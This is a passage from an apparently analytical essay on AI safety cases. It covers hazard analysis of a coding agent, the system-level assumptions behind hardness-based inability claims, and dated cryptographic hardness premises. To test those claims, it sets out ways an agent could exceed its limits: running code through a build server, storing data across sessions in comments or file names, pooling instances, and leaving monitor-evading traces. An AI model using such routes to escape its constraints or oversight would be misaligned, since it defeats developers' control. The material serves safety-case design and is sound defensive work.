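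The critique is partly a matter of emphasis, since Clymer and colleagues want continuous monitoring and the template includes a procedure for revising the case. For agents, the critique is most useful in design decisions, such as whether to give an agent an interpreter, a memory or permission to change files. Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a record of each known hazard and what the organisation is doing about it. If the log also recorded which inability claims depend on the absence of a tool, the developer would know which claims to reconsider before adding that tool.

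Feakins, Habli and Morgan sketch their own safety case for two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they list measures during development, at deployment and afterwards. The case is mostly an argument that the developer has reduced the risk. Careful development makes a dangerous capability less likely but doesn't show that the system lacks it, so an inability claim would still need tests or a proof.

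### Hazard analysis of a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues tried three established hazard analysis methods on a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the company from public documents and drew the system boundary around the whole organisation, including the engineers who prompt the agent, the people and software that review its code, the monitoring and the company's policies. Harm to society lies outside this boundary, although they note where it could follow.

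STECA is a method for finding gaps in an early design concept's plan of who controls what. A STECA analysis of the safety frameworks that developers publish found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents name someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it. A company may well have assigned that power internally, but outsiders can't check.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying how each instruction in a system could become unsafe. In one scenario, the oversight team stops an agent only after the agent has produced something harmful. This can happen even if no component breaks. The team may recognise the danger and follow the correct procedure, but the procedure takes too long.

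FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. It produced four patterns:

- Permission exceptions accumulate and monitoring rules disappear, while reviewers have to deal with more and more code.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task and reviewers use as their standard of what is normal.
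- Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

Replacing the model or letting the codebase grow directly affects inability arguments. Test results from the old model no longer apply to the system once the model is replaced, even if the scaffold stays the same. A growing codebase acts as a memory shared by many sessions, which an evaluator would not reproduce by giving the agent a fresh copy of a small project.

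Carlucci and colleagues describe the hazards they found as unconfirmed candidates. They had no operational data, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which they then reviewed. They didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because there wasn't enough public information to estimate either. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately tries to evade its monitors.

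The three methods help find changes or mistakes around the model that would make an earlier measurement irrelevant, but none of them measures what an agent can do. The accidental internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluation was one such mistake.

### Where a hardness theorem would fit

No published safety case appears to rest on a learning-hardness theorem. The cyber template lists mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a developer could use, but the evidence it then describes consists of test results, expert judgement, documentation and monitoring. Feakins, Habli and Morgan expect formal methods to have difficulty with large general-purpose networks.

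The template's notation, called Claims Arguments Evidence, makes it fairly easy to see where a theorem would go. Claims are statements about the world, evidence supports the lowest claims, and arguments connect the levels. A side-claim states what must be true for a particular step to work. For the lock, the relevant part of the diagram could look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The product cannot work out the secret positions from the log |
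| Argument | Divide the claim into one about the network and one about the rest of the product |
| Claim about the network | Training the network on the log will not teach it the positions |
| Evidence for that claim | The learning-hardness theorem |
| Side-claim | This network and its training meet the theorem's conditions |
| Claim about the rest | No tool, stored text, other instance or person supplies the positions |
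| Evidence for that claim | Tests of the whole product and checks of its permissions |

A critic could accept every line of the theorem's proof and still reject the side-claim, for instance because the training data contained worked solutions.

The theorem could also be what Barrett and colleagues call an external theory, a separately documented body of knowledge that a side-claim refers to. The developer would still have to show that the theory is appropriate and that the safety case applies it correctly.

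Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which must hold. They calculated that if the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the theorem made one part certain, the other six would still need about 99.1% each.

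## The system-level argument, assumption by assumption

Suppose a developer wants to claim "this agent cannot recover a hidden parity rule from its logs". The logs belong to the lock with 100-bit codes and record which codes opened it, and the hidden rule is the set of ten positions that count. A theorem about gradient training supports this claim only together with assumptions about the rest of the product. The strongest version of the argument needs seven:

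1. The system boundary includes everything the agent can call, install or build.
2. The harm requires the hard function, and no easier substitute will do.
3. No training stage supplied intermediate steps or a ladder of easier instances.
4. The passes, tokens and instances are few enough that the limit on one pass also holds for the whole system.
5. No tool computes the function or runs a learner that the theorem doesn't cover.
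6. Memory cannot collect examples for such a learner.
7. The bound has force at the actual problem size, and someone checks it again when any component changes.

If all seven assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. Training has not taught the network the rule or a way to find it (3), the network can't work it out while it runs (4), and nothing around the network can either (5 and 6). Under assumption 1, the developer has looked at everything around the network. Assumption 2 connects the function to the harm, and assumption 7 lets a statement about very long inputs apply to this product today.

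### What the agent can reach

An agent that can run shell commands can often install software, and an agent with internet access can call another company's model, so a list of the tools that came with the product is incomplete. Some tools also do more than their names suggest. If a build server runs every test in the repository overnight, an agent that can only edit files can still run code by writing it as a test, with a delay of a few hours.

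To establish assumption 1, the developer would need a closed environment with fixed software and very limited network access, and a red team that tries to get out and fails. A single overlooked connection makes the assumption false, as happened when models in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations turned out to have access to the open internet. The developer controls the boundary of a product it hosts, but a customer changes that boundary by connecting a mailbox, a database or a spreadsheet. If the weights are downloadable, nobody controls the boundary.

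### Whether the harm needs the hard function

Half of all codes open this lock, because half of all bit strings have an even number of ones at the ten positions. An intruder can therefore get in by trying codes at random or copying one from the log. The hardness of parity makes the ten positions hard to find, but the intruder doesn't need to know them.

Cryptographers establish assumption 2 with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could do the harm could also solve the hard problem with little extra work. Nobody has such a proof for writing malware or planning a biological attack. Even in cryptography, the proof may not cover the system as built. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents generate and test possible attacks before a person reviewed the results. This process found failures in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme,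 which should bind its user to a single message but could be opened to any message. In another, two different messages of equal length had the same digest, the short fingerprint that a signature covers. None of the eight attacks solved the underlying hard problem, because each failure was in the construction built on it.

The developer controls the wording of the claim, and whoever designs the target can block the easy routes they know about, but nobody controls which other routes exist.

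### What training supplied

Complete records of every training stage would establish assumption 3. One round of fine-tuning on worked solutions is enough to break it, since a single update was enough in Kim and Suzuki's simplified setting. The developer controls its own training, though it doesn't know everything about its data. Customers with fine-tuning access and anyone who has the weights can add another stage.

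A model's weights can't contain positions that someone chose after training, but they almost certainly contain the method for finding them, since GPT-5-Thinking set up the linear equations without a hint in Singhal and colleagues' tests. Read strictly, assumption 3 therefore fails for any capable language model. The argument then depends on the model lacking the room or the tools to apply that method.

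A real log can also contain easy instances. Someone who mistypes one digit and tries again leaves two entries that differ in a single position. If only one of the two codes opened the lock, that position counts. If such slips fall on random positions, it takes about 290 of them on average to reveal all ten positions that count, and no elimination is necessary. The parity theorem doesn't cover this log because it assumes random strings, and whether the strings are random depends on the people typing the codes, who probably don't know this.

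### How many steps the system gets

A cap on tokens, calls and instances would establish assumption 4 if the scaffold enforced it and the developer could show that the task needs more than the cap allows. Long chains of thought and automatic retries defeat the cap, as does pasting a partial result into a new session, which renews the budget. The developer sets the cap in a hosted product, but customers set it when they run their own scaffold.

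By He and colleagues' lemma, a system with a fixed number of passes is still a shallow circuit, but that doesn't put a low ceiling on its performance on the lock. With ten secret positions, the number of possible sets of positions grows no faster than the tenth power of the code length, so a shallow circuit of polynomial size can test all of them against the log in parallel. A real network is very unlikely to work this way, but the lemma doesn't exclude it.

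The lemma is stronger if the number of secret positions grows with the length of the code. The general task is then to solve linear equations modulo 2, and no TC⁰ circuit can do that on every input if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. A developer who relies on this would be assuming an unproven conjecture, and the hardness result would cover only worst-case inputs.

### Tools and stored examples

A program for Gaussian elimination has about 20 lines, so access to any general-purpose interpreter violates assumption 5. Many products not usually called interpreters would also violate it, such as a spreadsheet, a constraint solver or a database that accepts recursive queries. A person can also run the model's code and paste back the output, so the claim has to specify whether that person is inside the system boundary.

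The developer could establish the assumption by giving the agent only a few narrow tools and checking what each can compute, both alone and when the model calls it in a loop. Tests also help, but mainly when the agent finds the rule, because a failure to find it may only reflect the scaffold. Customers usually have the most control over whether the assumption holds, because they decide what to connect to the agent.

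The claim as worded already casts doubt on Assumption 6. A log is a collection of examples, and an agent that can read all of it needs no other memory. The assumption can hold only if the system shows the agent a few entries at a time and nothing carries over between sessions.

Only about 1.4 kilobytes needs to carry over between sessions. That is enough to hold 110 random entries, from which elimination determines all 100 unknowns about 99.9% of the time. An agent without a memory file could leave the entries in code comments, file names, support tickets or emails that it later reads. To establish the assumption, the developer would have to find every place where the agent can write something and read it in a later session. The developer controls the official memory, but the customer controls most of the other places.

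### The actual size, and later changes

Most of the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow and leave out constants. Establishing assumption 7 would require a bound with explicit constants for the actual code length, numerical precision and amount of data. The developer would also need a list of changes that trigger a new review. Clymer and colleagues ask for reassessment when scaffolds improve, but a new model, tool or data source can matter just as much.

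The developer controls its own releases and can require customers to report new connections, but it may not notice when an outside service adds a feature. Progress in mathematics, which nobody controls, can also weaken a bound even if the product stays the same.

### One claim in four configurations

The table follows the claim about the lock through four systems. The log has 200 random entries without errors.

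| Configuration | How it might find the positions | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model, fine-tuned on the log | Gradient training on the labels | 7: the bound is too weak at this size |
| Chain of thought, log in the prompt | Elimination written out in text | 4: the token budget may be large enough |
| Code tool and memory | A short program run on the stored entries | 5 and 6: the tool runs the learner, and the memory holds its examples |
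| Several instances, each assessed alone | Instances pool their entries | 1: the boundary leaves out the other instances |

The claim is probably true for the bare model, but the evidence comes from experiments in which fine-tuned networks stayed at chance. With ten positions and 200 entries, the lower bound for SGD is too weak to support the claim.

With a chain of thought, the outcome depends on reliability as well as length. Elimination takes up to about a million single-bit steps, though one token can hold several bits. Suppose a careful version takes 100,000 steps. A model that makes one error per 10,000 steps has about a 0.005% chance of a flawless run, but a tenfold gain in reliability raises that to 37%. The model can also check each result on entries it hasn't used. A limit of 20,000 tokens probably prevents this, but a limit of a million may not.

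The claim is false if the agent has a code tool, and no theorem about the network changes that. Memory matters when the agent sees only a few entries per session, because the agent can save entries across sessions until it has enough.

In the last configuration, ten instances each see 20 entries and have no tools that reach the rest of the log. Twenty labels are consistent with about 16.5 million of the 17 trillion possible subsets, so no single instance could identify the right one, however much computing power it had. Together the instances have all 200 entries, which are almost certainly consistent with only one subset, and the team can find that subset if one instance has an interpreter.

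### Targets that are hard for every efficient learner

An agent can recover the parity rule so easily because elimination works on error-free data. If some labels are wrong, the task becomes noisy parity, a standard problem in cryptography. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines each entry as a random string a with a label b = a·s + e modulo 2, where s marks the secret positions and e flips the label when it equals 1, which happens with probability below one half. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that, for long enough strings, no efficient algorithm recovers a random s with constant probability.

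This assumption covers every efficient algorithm, whichever component runs it, so it still applies under most scaffolding. Tools and extra instances let an agent search faster, but that hardly matters if the search is large enough. If a 128-bit key can only be found by trying every possibility, a million instances that each tested a billion keys a second for a year would cover about one part in 10^16 of the possible keys.

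For a target like this, the developer no longer has to worry much about worked solutions in the training data, the length of the chain or the number of stored examples. The main question is whether the agent can reach the key. It may be in a configuration file or a backup, or an employee may send it to anyone who asks politely. Security engineers know how to check access to a key, which is much easier than checking everything an interpreter could compute. (The SHA-256 task from the program-search experiments is not such a target, because its rule is public and has no key.)

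Assumptions 1, 2 and 7 remain, and a common mistake is to make the codes too short. With 100-bit codes and one label in ten wrong, an agent with a long log could repeatedly pick 100 entries at random until it finds a set that is all correct and determines every position. All 100 are correct about once in 38,000 tries, and fewer than a third of those sets determine every position, so the agent would need about 130,000 attempts on average, which a laptop can finish in minutes. With 1,000-bit codes, the same method would take more than 10^45 attempts, but better methods exist, so even that number doesn't guarantee that the codes are hard to learn.

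### Why a hardness assumption needs a date

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried and failed to find efficient algorithms, but part of that belief turned out to be wrong in November 2026.

The results concern learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that works modulo a larger number and adds small errors instead of flipping bits. Two US cryptography standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on it: ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use a version with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure and treat structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind these schemes, as being as hard to break as generic ones.

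On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal research version of Claude, with machine-checked proofs. Three of them support the security of lattice cryptography, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of certain lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) × log n), ignoring smaller factors, where n is the size of each structured component and k is the number of components. For a fixed k, this grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems can no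 longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

The attack is still impractical against the deployed standards. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even on the smallest versions. The formula n^(log₂ n) alone gives only 2^64 for n = 256, the value in both standards, and the rest of the estimate comes from constants and the dependence on k. The standards also reach higher security levels by raising k rather than n, so the slow growth of the attack's running time in n doesn't make those levels easier to break.

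A safety case could have used any of the premises in this table, and the results affect them differently.

| Premise | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is true | False since October |
| Structured lattice problems of fixed rank are hard for quantum computers as n grows | False for some important versions since November |
| Nobody can feasibly break ML-KEM at its deployed sizes with a known attack | Still holds, but researchers expect the new attack to improve |
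| Generic lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Still an assumption, with stronger support than before |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that some logic problems take time exponential in the number of variables, and many hardness results depended on it. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it doesn't speed up any problem that fits in a computer. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT use the result to derive an attack on structured lattices. This attack runs on ordinary computers, so it is more relevant to most agents than a quantum attack, but it also has no practical advantage at any realistic size.

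Experts drew different conclusions from the lattice results. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them, but that projections urgently needed re-evaluation in light of what AI can now do. These positions are compatible, because a key can be safe today and still give little support to a claim about the next twenty years.

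Public knowledge can also lag behind private knowledge. Anthropic showed its results to several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication. During that time, a safety case elsewhere could have cited an assumption that a few people already knew to be false. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies said AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

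A hardness premise should therefore specify the exact problem and its size, the kind of computer it assumes, the best known attack and the date of the last review. CIRG advises designing systems so that operators can quickly replace a broken scheme. This advice also applies to safety cases, which should identify the claims that fail if the scheme is broken.

Even with a date attached, a hardness assumption usually rests on the fact that people haven't found an efficient algorithm, but an AI model found this one. If the agent in the safety case can do research at that level, "no known algorithm" is weaker evidence about what it could do, especially over a long deployment. This is a reason to prefer problems with a large margin and to avoid newly proposed ones, though it doesn't make a 128-bit key easy to find.

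### Two weaker claims

A developer who can't defend all seven assumptions could narrow the claim to a restricted deployment. For example, the lock's agent could be limited to 20 log entries in total, with no interpreter, no lasting memory and no contact with other instances. The claim would then cover only this configuration and would stop applying when someone changed it.

This version can be very strong, but its strength comes mostly from the restrictions. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so a system with m labels can name the right subset with probability at most 2^m divided by the number of subsets. For 20 labels and ten positions, that is about one in 16.5 million. The bound holds for any learner, regardless of computing power, and needs no theorem about gradient training. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a control argument than to an inability argument,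 since it depends on measures that someone has to enforce. The restrictions also make the agent less useful. An agent that can't read the log is of little use for maintaining the lock, and customers will ask for more access.

The other option is to keep the theorem but use it only as evidence about reasoning inside a single pass. The developer would concede that the agent might find the rule, but argue that it probably can't do so without leaving traces, such as a long calculation in its chain of thought or a program that reads many log entries. A monitor could then check for those traces. The theorems on shallow circuits suit this use well, and the agent can keep its tools.

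It gives a weaker assurance, though. The theorems set no useful limit for ten positions, so the developer would still need experiments to test what the model can do without visible steps. The traces may also look harmless, since a call to a linear algebra library is routine in many jobs.

For the lock, limiting access to the log is the better choice where the developer or customer can enforce it. Monitoring makes more sense for a coding agent, which is nearly useless without an interpreter. Neither approach works for weights that anyone can download, because users can build whatever system they like and nobody else will see the traces.
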